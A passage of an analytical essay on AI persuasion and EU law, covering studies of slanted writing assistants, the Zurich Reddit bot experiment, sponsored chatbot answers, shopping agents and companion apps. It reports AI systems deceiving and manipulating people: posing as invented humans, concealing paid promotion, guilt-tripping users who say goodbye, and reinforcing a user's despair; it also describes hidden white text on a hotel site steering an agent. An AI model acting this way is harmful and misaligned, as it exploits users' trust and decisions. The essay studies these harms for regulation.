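A rule based on counting words or claims, as ACMA counted frames, would be a poor one, though it would be possible in principle and easy to check. A chatbot explaining a tax form also makes many claims quickly, and that is what the user wants.

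People were bad at noticing when a persuader's claims were false. The share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's feeling that the persuader had lied or made things up. People also felt they learned about as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. But many people talk with a chatbot every day, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would sustain or increase the effect.

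### The Zurich comments on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers used dozens of accounts to post AI-generated comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Unlike the participants in the experiments above, the forum's members had not agreed to take part in a study. The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 comments in a forum with 3.8 million members. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, the researchers screened the comments for harmful or unethical content before posting them.

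That review evidently didn't rule out invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* found that the accounts had posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

The AI comments were reportedly three to six times as persuasive as human ones, a figure that PC Gamer put in the headline of *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment*. The university told 404 Media (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*) that the results would not be published, which makes them hard to check. They aren't far out of line with the controlled experiments, though. In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, which used a different measure, the AI systems shifted opinion nearly three times as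 far as ordinary members of the public did.

The forum's moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation" and pointed out that it broke their rules on automated accounts and undisclosed AI. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the researchers' conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", according to Dataconomy's *The Reddit experiment that exposed AI's quiet power to persuade* (2025). The researchers defended the experiment, citing the benefits of understanding AI persuasion. The university at first stood by its approval of the study, but the principal investigator received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

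The laboratory studies concealed things from people who had agreed to take part, and Bhat and colleagues told their participants afterwards about the assistant's slant. A person who went to a forum to discuss a sexual assault, and confided in an AI posing as a survivor, had no such protection. The forum researchers could have argued that asking for consent would have ruined their experiment, because people who expect AI comments read differently, but the laboratory studies obtained consent despite the concealment.

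### Which of these techniques would be subliminal?

None of these experiments would count as subliminal under the narrow definition, because people saw all the text. The answer is more complicated under the four kinds of unawareness.

| Technique | The stimulus | Who is behind it | How it works | What it does to them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted writing assistant | Aware | Mostly unaware that it favoured a side | Mostly unaware | Mostly unaware |
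| Chatbot that argues openly | Aware | Aware of the attempt to persuade, but not always told it was AI | Partly aware | Not established |
| Zurich comments | Aware | Unaware | Partly aware | Not established |

The writing assistant fits the broad definition best. Its users knew that software was suggesting words, but most didn't realise that it was pushing them towards one side or had affected what they wrote. The slant also met Bermúdez and colleagues' requirement that a technique be systematic, since 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported the intended view.

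A commercial assistant might accidentally pick up a slant from its training data without suggesting anything false. An authority would then have little to rely on except the broad definition of "subliminal". But the company might reasonably complain that it had no warning, because any model trained on human writing will favour some opinions.

Whether a chatbot that argues openly fits the broad definition depends on how much people have to understand about how it persuades them. They know that it is trying to persuade them with facts, but probably not that the number of claims matters more than their accuracy. It would still be strange to call an argument subliminal for that reason. If many of the claims are false, "deceptive" describes the problem better.

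The same is true of the Zurich comments. The forum's members had invited people to change their minds, so they knew about the attempt but were wrong about who was making it. An authority could argue that they also didn't understand how the comments worked, since an invented trauma counsellor's opinion carries a weight that a chatbot's would not, but it would be easier to prove that the counsellor didn't exist.

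### How researchers measure what people noticed

Apart from the narrow definition, all of this depends on knowing what people were unaware of. The easiest way to find out is to ask them, as Jakesch and colleagues did, but their question combined two ideas by asking whether the suggestions were "balanced and reasonable". Somebody could notice that every suggestion criticised social media and still agree, because they thought social media deserved it. This may partly explain why the rate of noticing was much lower among people who shared the assistant's opinion.

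Self-report would also be a problem in a legal dispute because people would know which answer helps their case. Even an honest claimant could misremember what they used to think. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants to recall their opinion from before the task, and found that the assistant had slightly shifted those answers too.

Researchers can also start with open questions and mention influence only later. Jakesch and colleagues asked participants what they thought the study was about, and only about 14% mentioned an effect on people's opinions. This approach avoids suggesting the idea to participants, but they may leave out something they noticed but thought unimportant. Bhat and colleagues' replay was much more detailed, and several participants realised only while watching it that their argument had drifted.

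A replay is awkward as evidence because an interviewer who stops at each suggestion and asks what the person had been planning to write draws attention to the influence. It then becomes hard to tell what the person had noticed at the time from what they worked out later. A company's lawyer would compare it to coaching a witness. The same concern kept Hackenburg and colleagues from asking participants in the 2026 study whether they had been talking with AI, because most took part in several conversations and the question could have affected the later ones.

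A third method would be to make users guess which way the assistant leaned, just as experimenters make people guess which word flashed on a screen. The result wouldn't depend on how confident people are or how they interpret "balanced". Suppose 70% of users choose the right side out of two. We would expect that result if 40% knew and the other 60% guessed blindly, because half of the guessers would be right. So around 60% of users probably hadn't noticed the slant.

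The result would mean almost nothing for a single claimant, because anyone has an even chance of guessing correctly. Users could also work out the answer from their own essay when asked, even if they noticed nothing while writing it. A person who correctly identifies the slant may still not know that it changed their opinion.

An authority would do best to measure awareness and influence in the same group of users. If the assistant shifted opinion even among those who couldn't say which side it favoured, the authority would have reasonable evidence of an influence that they didn't notice. The lack of complaints on Reddit is much weaker evidence. Dataconomy reports that nobody in the forum flagged the Zurich accounts, but some readers may have suspected them and not reported it.

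### From a changed opinion to a breach of the ban

Even perfect evidence that people were unaware of the influence would prove only that the technique was used. Moving from 50 to 62 on a scale of agreement is neither a distorted decision nor a significant harm. If enough people moved that far shortly before an election, some would vote differently, and a vote is a decision. But it is hard to describe a changed vote as physical, psychological, financial or economic harm to anyone, and the legislators did not adopt the Future of Life Institute's proposal to include harm to society.

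In Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study, participants also received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI system gave about 21 pence more than a control group, and about 15 pence more than people who had talked with professional canvassers. The researchers had instructed the AI to explain what donations achieve. Giving away 21 pence does not cause significant harm, and the AI's approach looks more like lawful persuasion than distortion if its explanation was accurate.

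Losing a larger sum would be more serious, but no ethics committee would let researchers test whether a chatbot can persuade people to give up their savings. Experiments can therefore show that a technique works and that people don't notice it, but evidence of serious harm will have to come from companies' records or from people who have already suffered it.

The experiment closest to a harmful decision concerned hiring. The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes participants who chose between job applicants with or without AI recommendations. They showed little bias without recommendations, but followed severely biased ones about 90% of the time. The résumés were artificial, but a real applicant who lost a job this way could suffer economic harm, and Article 5(1)(a) covers harm to "another person". It would be hard to show that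 the AI used a prohibited technique, because some participants may have recognised the bias and followed the recommendations anyway.

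## Advertising inside chatbot answers

Most of the experiments on AI persuasion were about opinions, but companies have a stronger financial reason to influence what people buy. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By August it had also launched them in Britain, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

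### What OpenAI sells and what it promises

The advertisements appear below ChatGPT's answers, for adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. Someone who asks about recipes might see one for a grocery delivery service. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the system chooses advertisements based on factors including the content and intent of the conversation and how much advertisers bid. If users allow it, the system can also draw on their past chats, though OpenAI did not initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area. OpenAI doesn't place advertisements near conversations about health or politics.

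OpenAI's most important promise is that advertising does not influence ChatGPT's answers. It says that advertisements run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot "shape, rank, or alter" what ChatGPT writes. By default, ChatGPT has no access to the advertisement below its answer. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a custom language model that interprets what the user wants over several turns and runs the ad auction, so the conversation does affect the advertising.

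Outsiders could partly test this. Free users can turn off advertisements if they accept lower usage limits, so a researcher could ask the same questions with and without advertisements and count how often the answers recommend advertisers' products. A clear difference would suggest that OpenAI had broken its promise. Finding no difference would be less informative, because OpenAI could be favouring its advertisers on every account.

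An advertisement in its own labelled box is very different from a hidden frame in a film, but the label's design still matters. SEO-DAY's *ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that in June OpenAI shortened "Sponsored" to "Ad" and moved the label from the top left of the box to the right side of each advertisement. "Ad" is the plainer word, but people may be less likely to notice it on the right.

A newer format is closer to the experiments on persuasion. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an advertisement talk with a chatbot that represents the business. Choi (2026), in the Korean outlet iNews24, reports that OpenAI labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers. Users should therefore know that the chatbot represents the business, just as customers know that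 a salesperson works for the shop.

Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google had put advertisements in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results, but not in its Gemini chatbot app.

### Sponsors inside the answer

Whoever runs a chatbot can easily put a sponsor's message in its answers by adding a sentence to its system prompt that tells it to favour a certain product. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which 23 leading models received a gentle instruction of this kind. Most recommended the sponsor's flight, although it cost about twice as much as the alternative.

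*Just Ask for a Table* repeated the experiment on 12 models, with similar results, and then looked for ways users could protect themselves. The most effective was a short request for a table. With this request, the ten open models recommended the sponsor 47 times less often on average, and the two OpenAI models stopped recommending it. A table probably helps because the chatbot has to give the same facts about every flight, which makes the sponsor's higher price hard to leave out. However, this only protects users who think to ask for a table.

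Sponsored material can also reach an answer without the chatbot company's agreement. *The AI platform updates agencies need on their radar*, from the British advertising trade body IPA, describes articles that TIME makes for the programs AI companies use to collect text from websites. The articles include information that brands have paid to supply. The "sponsored" label may disappear when a chatbot combines this information with other sources to make a recommendation. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, has reportedly blocked TIME's sponsored content from influencing its models. A company that hadn't noticed the sponsorship would be in much the same position as the stations that broadcast the "RATS" advertisement without knowing about the word.

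### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

The best evidence of how well hidden promotion works comes from Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to choose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles. Some used a search engine, and the others used a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers randomly chose a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so someone who ignored all promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

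Each of the five groups had about 400 people. Participants could name books they thought were promoted, and the detection score in the table is the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Anyone who noticed no bias scored zero.

| How people looked for a book | Chose a sponsored book | Average detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that listed sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
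| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to promote sponsored books and conceal this | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Showing the sponsored books first made little difference. Telling the chatbot to persuade people had a large effect, but only 22% of the people who used that version reported any bias. Those who noticed it usually named the right books.

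The researchers also analysed how the chatbots had promoted the books. Participants were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had added warnings and reservations about the others, or had described them in a few flat words. The chatbots also praised the sponsored books much more, but this predicted people's choices less well. The chatbots chose these tactics themselves, so the analysis can't prove that the tactics caused the choices. Outright false claims were rare, so to detect the bias a user would have had to notice what was missing, as with the slanted writing assistants.

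The persuasive chatbot raised the share of participants choosing a sponsored book from about 27 in 100 with the neutral chatbot to about 61. If it put nobody off a sponsored book, it caused 34 of those 61 choices, or 56%. A participant who chose a sponsored book could therefore say that the chatbot had probably caused their choice, which a typical borrower in the loan example could not. For the chatbot that concealed its aim, the same calculation gives 14 of 41 choices, or 34%. Concealment made the chatbot less persuasive, but it also made people less likely to notice the promotion and left a typical participant unable to show that the chatbot had changed their choice.

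We know less about how well this would work when people are spending their own money. After choosing, participants could keep the book or take $1 instead, and in every group more than 60% took the dollar. Salvi and colleagues point out that people who had talked with a persuasive chatbot kept their book as often as anyone else, and they interpret this as genuine conviction. But the books cost $7.40 on average, so the majority who took $1 instead can't have cared much which one they had chosen. Someone choosing a mortgage may be much harder to steer.

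When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let people choose again, the share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups with persuasive chatbots, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. The share barely changed in the search engine group.

### What a label tells people

The warning and labels reduced the share choosing a sponsored book by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. With groups of this size, the true effect could plausibly range from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about one. The comparison is also a little less reliable because the researchers recruited the group with labels two weeks after finishing with the group without them. The results don't show that labels do nothing, but even a 12-point drop would leave most of the chatbot's effect intact.

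The low detection score among people who saw the labels is harder to interpret. The survey asked whether they had perceived bias or promotional steering, and someone who had seen a clear "Sponsored" label might have answered no because nothing seemed hidden. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people registered the label without applying it to the chatbot's arguments. This seems likely, because people can't tell from a label on one book that the chatbot deliberately described the other four badly.

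Disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade may work better. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared about 500 people who saw a label identifying a chatbot as AI with similar groups who saw no label or learned that the chatbot intended to persuade them. Disclosing the intent made the chatbot less persuasive. People can't have learned much from the AI label, because 98% of those who saw no label knew they were talking with an AI chatbot anyway. The AI Act's separate duty to tell people they are dealing with AI is therefore unlikely to protect anyone from a hidden sponsor.

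That result may not contradict the book experiment, where the warning could have had an effect too small to detect with certainty. Its participants also had a practical task to finish, and people who want a book may not stop to think about why the chatbot recommends a particular one.

People often miss advertising in older media too. *Paid to Look Like Truth* (2026) cites a study of 800 adults in which only 9% recognised native advertisements, which resemble the articles around them. *Evaluating and Pricing Advertisements in AI-Generated Responses* (2026) cites a study by Tang and colleagues in which many readers of AI answers didn't recognise a sponsored recommendation even when it was disclosed.

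### A visible message with a hidden purpose

"Eat Popcorn" was supposed to be invisible, but its purpose would have been obvious to anyone who saw it. People can read a sponsored chatbot answer, but they don't know that a seller has paid for it. One of the 48 participants in a survey reported in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) feared that hidden advertisements in chatbots would lead to "unconscious biased choices". Such an advertisement isn't subliminal under the narrow definition, because the person is aware of the stimulus, but it is under the broad one, because they are unaware of the influence attempt.

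Rules on disclosure avoid this disagreement. The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair. One is using editorial content in the media to promote a product without making clear that the seller has paid for it. Another is showing search results without clearly disclosing paid advertisements or payments for higher ranking. An authority has to prove that somebody paid and that consumers weren't told. It doesn't have to measure what consumers noticed, and the company can't defend itself by showing that a few users guessed about the payment.

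These are conduct bans, like the broadcasting rules on subliminal messages, but they were not written for chatbots. A chatbot's answer to "which flight should I book?" is much like a search result, since it puts some products ahead of others. An answer to "how do I get over jet lag?" that praises one brand of sleeping pill is more like a magazine article, though a chatbot isn't obviously part of "the media". If neither item on the list applied, an authority could use the Directive's general rule against concealing commercial intent. It would then have to show that the concealment was likely to affect an average consumer's decision, and the book experiment would be useful evidence. EU media law also requires advertising to be recognisable, but it applies to audiovisual services and so would not cover most text chatbots.

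In the United States, the FTC's endorsement guides call for clear disclosure when an endorser has a connection with the seller that the audience wouldn't expect and that could affect how much people trust the endorsement. Payment for a chatbot's recommendation seems to meet both conditions. The FTC developed the guides for endorsers such as reviewers and celebrities, but an institution can also be an endorser, so the FTC could argue that the company running the chatbot is one. The guides explain the general law against deceptive practices and aren't themselves binding. The FTC would have an easier case against a chatbot that presents a paid recommendation as impartial advice than it would have had against the subliminal message "Eat Popcorn", which made no false claim.

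Disclosure rules have gaps, however. If an online shop tells its own chatbot to promote its most profitable products, there may be nothing to label, because no outside sponsor has paid. But the chatbot could still disparage the cheaper products, just as the chatbots in the experiment disparaged unsponsored books. A customer would expect a shop to want to make money, but perhaps not that the friendly assistant comparing two washing machines is part of the effort. Requiring the shop to disclose what it had told the chatbot to aim for would help more than a label on one machine.

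Salvi and colleagues propose going beyond disclosure by separating recommendations from commercial objectives, having independent auditors inspect system prompts, or restricting the persuasive techniques shopping chatbots can use. OpenAI's separate advertising system is a voluntary version of the first proposal. Auditing is probably the most useful of the three for an authority checking whether a company has kept a promise like OpenAI's.

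### The exception for ordinary advertising

Recital 29 of the AI Act says that "common and legitimate commercial practices", such as advertising, should not "in themselves" count as harmful manipulation if they comply with the law. An advertisement can still be manipulative for some other reason. Disclosure rules are also relevant to the ban, because a company that illegally hides a sponsor can't rely on this part of the recital. An authority would still have to prove distortion and significant harm.

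The European Commission's Guidelines likewise say that using AI to adapt advertisements to people's preferences is not inherently manipulative, as long as the advertiser doesn't use prohibited techniques or exploit vulnerabilities in harmful ways. By contrast, a company may not secretly read its customers' emotions to time its offers. According to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog, the Guidelines also say that the Act's separate ban on social scoring doesn't cover targeted commercial advertising that meets certain conditions.

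That example is especially relevant to chatbots, because a conversation reveals a lot about a person's mood. An advertising system that infers from several messages that someone needs running shoes is doing roughly what a good shop assistant does, but one that waits until someone is exhausted to offer an expensive holiday targets the moment when they are least likely to think carefully. The two can be hard to separate, because a sentence like "I've had an awful week and I want to get away" expresses both an interest in holidays and a state of mind. OpenAI tells users that their conversations affect the advertisements they see, which makes its system more like the open example in the Guidelines than the secret one. An investigator could test whether any such system was exploiting bad moods by checking whether it showed the same holiday to people who mentioned wanting one cheerfully.

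The ban applies only where the harm is significant, but news coverage made it sound broader. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reported that websites would not be allowed to use AI "to trick users into spending money".

### When an agent does the shopping

An AI agent can buy a product as well as recommend it. OpenAI launched personal agents called Dots in September 2026 and extended them in December to the Plus plan worldwide, including in the European Economic Area (*Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). A Dot might notice that a user's internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal.

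Dots can pay through ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced in November for Pro subscribers in the United States (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). Ortiz reports that American Plus subscribers got it on 2 December (*Dots opens up*, 2026). For now, users see the items and the total, and approve each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. Steele quotes OpenAI as expecting people to eventually "delegate purchases entirely to their agent" within limits they have set, such as a maximum price (*OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, 2026).

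How a company earns money from an agent affects whose interests the agent is likely to serve. OpenAI's Dots are available on paid plans. *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026) reports that OpenAI takes no share of purchases to start with. Meta's agent, Muse, is free, and Meta plans to fund it by taking a cut of transactions, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). A cut gives the company a reason to want people to buy something and to favor sellers who pay a larger share.

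Sellers will want to influence agents too. Suppose someone asks an agent for a hotel in Lisbon for under €150 a night. One hotel uses white text on its website's white background to tell AI agents that it is the best match for every traveller. The agent reads the text and chooses that hotel.

If the user has to approve the booking, the EU ban can be applied without much strain. The user sees one hotel and a price, and takes a decision without knowing why the agent left out the others, much like the participants in the search engine experiment. (An agent may also leave out options for more innocent reasons. Steele notes that Amazon moved to block Muse from shopping on its site, so Muse's users may get a narrower comparison than they realise.)

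If the user fully delegates the booking to an agent, they learn about the hotel when the confirmation arrives. The hidden text on the hotel's website is outside their consciousness, but only because they never perceived it, even unconsciously. If an experimenter showed them the hidden sentence beside another one and made them guess which was on the website, they would do no better than chance. The broad definition doesn't fit much better. The user is unaware of an influence attempt, but the attempt was aimed at the agent, and the Guidelines refer to effects on a *person's* decisions or opinions.

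If an authority interpreted "beyond a person's consciousness" to cover anything that affects a person's affairs without their knowledge, the phrase would no longer separate hidden influence from ordinary service. It would cover everything a fully delegated agent does, including finding the best hotel at the lowest price, because people delegate such tasks so that they don't have to think about them.

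Article 5(1)(a) also requires that a person take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The only decision this user took was to delegate to the agent. If the company behind the agent had concealed that hotels pay it to favor them, an authority could argue that the company deceived the user into delegating, and "deceptive" would describe this better than "subliminal". That argument wouldn't work against the hotel, which had no part in the decision to delegate. The ban also requires the use of an AI system, and the hotel might not be using one, because a web page with white text on it isn't an AI system.

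The law on human agents may be a better guide. Under English law, a buyer's agent who secretly takes money from the seller breaches a duty to the buyer, who doesn't have to prove that the payment changed the agent's choice. Like the FCC's policy on subliminal messages, this rule applies whether or not the secret influence worked. A similar rule for AI agents could require the provider to disclose any payment from sellers and to act in the user's interests. It would cover Meta's cut of transactions more easily than the hotel's white text. Nobody has paid the agent's provider in the hotel case, so the remedy has to be against the hotel, or against the provider for failing to protect its agent.

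It could be easier to prove that the text changed an agent's choice than a human shopper's. An investigator can't make a person forget a hotel choice and choose again, but could run the same agent on the same request 100 times with the white text and 100 times without it. If the agent chose the hotel 70 times with the text and 10 times without, the text very probably caused the booking. The investigator would need the version of the agent that made the booking and a copy of the website as it was that day. OpenAI says that purchases under full delegation would come with "clear records of authorization", but those records would show that the user had allowed the agent to spend the money, not why it chose that hotel.

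## Companion chatbots that exploit attachment

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer friendship, romance or emotional support. Their makers sell subscriptions, extra features and sometimes advertising, and they usually earn more the longer people keep talking. Many users say goodbye before they leave, as they would to a friend, which gives the app one more chance to keep them talking.

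### Replies to a goodbye

For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp sent 200 farewells to each of six popular companion apps. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user and exchanged four messages with the companion, then the researchers sent a standard farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether the companion's reply was emotionally manipulative.

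| App | Share of replies judged manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. It leaves out Flourish, a well-being app owned by a public benefit corporation. The average for all six is 31%.

The most common tactic, used in 34% of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?"). Other replies implied that leaving would hurt the companion, demanded an answer, or hinted at something the user would miss. In 13%, the companion wrote as if it could physically stop the user, for example by grabbing their arm. A few ignored the goodbye.

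It's debatable whether "You're leaving already?" is manipulative, since friends say it too. But without the replies that used this tactic, about a quarter of the five apps' replies would still count as manipulative.

It is harder to say who was responsible. Users create many of the characters on Character.AI, so a possessive reply may reflect a user's idea of a jealous boyfriend rather than a company's plan to keep people online. De Freitas and colleagues didn't establish whether the replies came from the companies' instructions, training or something else. Flourish's result suggests that a company can avoid such replies.

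### Why people stayed

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults talk with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot either replied neutrally or used one of five tactics, and participants could then leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they were to stop using such an app.

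| Companion's reply | Further messages | Further seconds | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 0.2 | 16 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.6 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.6 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.5 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 1.0 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.9 | 42 | 70 |

All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer than a neutral goodbye did. The promise of "one more thing" worked best. People rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply, but were no more likely to say they would abandon the app. An authority that relied on complaints would therefore probably hear about the grabbed-arm tactic and miss this more effective one.

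Enjoyment wasn't what kept people in the conversation. Those the companion told about "one more thing" were more curious than others but didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more than others did. Some of the other tactics made people angry, and angry people wrote more messages, often to object. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people had replied after the tactic. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it. One person whose arm the companion had "grabbed" offered to talk again "Maybe after 8:00 pm EST".

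These users could read every word, and many could see what the companion was doing. The companion still influenced them, partly because it is rude to leave while someone is still talking. Subliminal advertising, by contrast, was supposed to work because nobody noticed the flashed word.

An important weakness of the experiment is that the researchers told participants when to say goodbye. People who decide to leave because they are tired or late for work might ignore the companion more readily. On the other hand, the participants had known their companions for only 15 minutes, which may be why guilt had no measurable effect. Someone who has confided in a companion for a year could find "I exist solely for you" much harder to ignore.

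The AI Act's term "purposefully manipulative" describes these tactics better than "subliminal" does. De Freitas and colleagues write that the tactics fit the Act's description of subliminal techniques, but they don't under the narrow definition. A single delay is far too small to be a significant harm. The most effective tactic kept people about 82 seconds longer than a neutral goodbye did. Three such delays a day for a year would take up about 25 hours, assuming users never learned to ignore the tactic. Even that might not be a significant harm unless it displaced sleep, work or time with other people.

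### Two companions in the Guidelines

The European Commission gives two contrasting examples of companion apps. The first, which would probably breach Article 5(1)(a), imitates human speech, behaviour and emotions, and uses emotional cues to influence what its users feel and think. It makes them emotionally dependent and encourages "addiction-like behaviour", which could lead to suicidal behaviour or harm to others. The second also seems human and is designed to respond to emotions, which makes people use it more, but the Commission places it outside the ban because it is unlikely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment.

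The two apps could have almost the same design. They differ in what happens to their users, which a developer may not know until many people have used the app for months. An authority can therefore use the examples to decide what to look for, but they give a company little help in deciding what to build.

Heavy use alone wouldn't distinguish the harmful app from the harmless one, because the Commission accepts that the harmless app also makes people more engaged. A finding that heavy users are lonelier or more depressed than light users wouldn't either, since lonely people may use companions more. If the company had A/B-tested a feature, an authority could compare the two groups' sleep, contact with friends and attempts to cut down on using the app.

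Suicidal behaviour is much harder to study this way because it is rare. If a feature raised the rate of a serious outcome over some period from 1 in 10,000 users to 2 in 10,000, an authority would need about 235,000 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Only a large company has that many users, and it couldn't ethically run such a test once it suspected the danger. But it might already have the data if it had released the feature gradually for ordinary technical reasons.

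The Commission doesn't require an authority to wait until serious harm has occurred. In discussing addiction-like behaviour, it says that the timing of the harm doesn't matter as long as the harm is reasonably likely. An authority could also treat two apps differently because of the companies' precautions, even if both apps lead some users to become dependent. For example, one company might have tested for dependence and changed its design, while the other rewarded its staff for longer sessions.

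Cases involving children could be easier to prove under the ban in Article 5(1)(b), which covers AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. An authority using this ban doesn't have to show that the system impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission's examples include a system that simulates emotions so that children form an unhealthy attachment and spend longer with it. But the Commission says loneliness isn't a specific social or economic situation, because anyone can experience it. A lonely adult would therefore usually have to rely on Article 5(1)(a).

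### Harm from months of small exchanges

Joshua Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act: Large Language Model Chatbots and the Danger of Mirrors*, doubts that the Act can prevent the harm companion chatbots are most likely to do. In his view, a chatbot can reinforce someone's despair over weeks, months or years by reflecting their own mood and reasoning back at them. Each conversation seems insignificant, and an investigator who read any one might find nothing wrong.

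Krook's main example is a Belgian man, already very anxious about climate change, who died by suicide after six weeks of intensive conversations with a chatbot called Eliza. According to press reports that Krook cites, the chatbot systematically reinforced his pessimism, told him falsely that his wife and children were dead, and promised that he and it would live together in heaven. His widow believes he would still be alive without the chatbot. The company behind Eliza was Chai Research, whose app had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five apps that used them. The two findings are years apart, but they suggest that an app's replies to a goodbye aren't a good guide to its more serious dangers.

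Krook sees several obstacles to applying Article 5(1)(a) to this case. The article requires the chatbot to have manipulated the man "purposefully", but the company wanted to hold his attention, and his death didn't serve that aim. He was also already in despair, so it would be difficult to attribute his death to the chatbot. Krook considers whether talk of heaven might have worked subliminally, by priming the man to think about death, but accepts that this would be very hard to prove.

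Krook also thinks that labels saying "this is AI" won't help much. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the original Eliza chatbot in the 1960s, was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with it, even though they knew it was a machine. Krook cites research funded by Meta in which people trusted an application more when they knew it used AI.

Recital 29 of the Act expressly includes harm that accumulates over time. Krook concedes this, though he cites Recital 16 of Parliament's 2023 draft. The European Commission adds that short-lived effects can matter if they occur frequently.

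But the recital covers only which harm counts. An authority must still identify a technique and a decision it distorted, which is difficult when there were 500 conversations and no obvious turning point. The best approach would be to treat the whole pattern as the technique. Investigators could take the conversation at several stages, change the user's mood from hopeless to hopeful, and see whether the chatbot agreed with him either way. If it did, that would be evidence that it tended systematically to reinforce whatever the user felt. They would still have to show that this tendency contributed to his decision.

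Krook finds some support for that last step in the British inquest into the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old to whom Instagram and Pinterest had recommended thousands of images and videos about depression and self-harm. The coroner concluded that she died while suffering from depression and "the negative effects of online content". Krook treats this as a precedent for cumulative harm. The inquest shows that an official can reach such a conclusion without finding one decisive image, but inquests don't determine legal liability, and a British coroner's conclusion doesn't bind EU courts.

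Krook would prefer that the Act classify therapeutic chatbots as high-risk, which would give their makers duties before anyone came to harm. He considers this unlikely in the near future and turns to other areas of law, including data protection and consumer protection. The proceedings against companion companies have also relied mostly on other areas of law.

### The cases against Character.AI and Replika

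In the best-known lawsuit, filed in Florida in 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), she claimed that the chatbots fostered an emotionally and sexually exploitative relationship with him, reinforced his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death.

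Character.AI argued that the US First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech, the defence that had succeeded for Ozzy Osbourne. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway declined to treat the output as speech at that early stage of the case. She also allowed product liability claims to proceed over defects in the app's design, but not over the ideas its characters expressed.

That distinction works well for a missing age check, but less well for a companion that pleads with people to stay, because the alleged defect is a tendency to write certain sentences. A court could call the tendency design and each sentence expression, but the company can't change one without changing the other. No appeal court decided the question in Garcia's case, which ended in a mediated settlement with the family, according to KPRC AM 950's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20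 Million* (2026).

Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, counts settlements in five wrongful-death cases and writes that these and other actions establish "concrete legal liability". This goes too far, because a company can settle without a court finding that it did anything wrong. The settlements show that such claims can be worth paying to end, but not whether a jury would have found that a chatbot caused a death.

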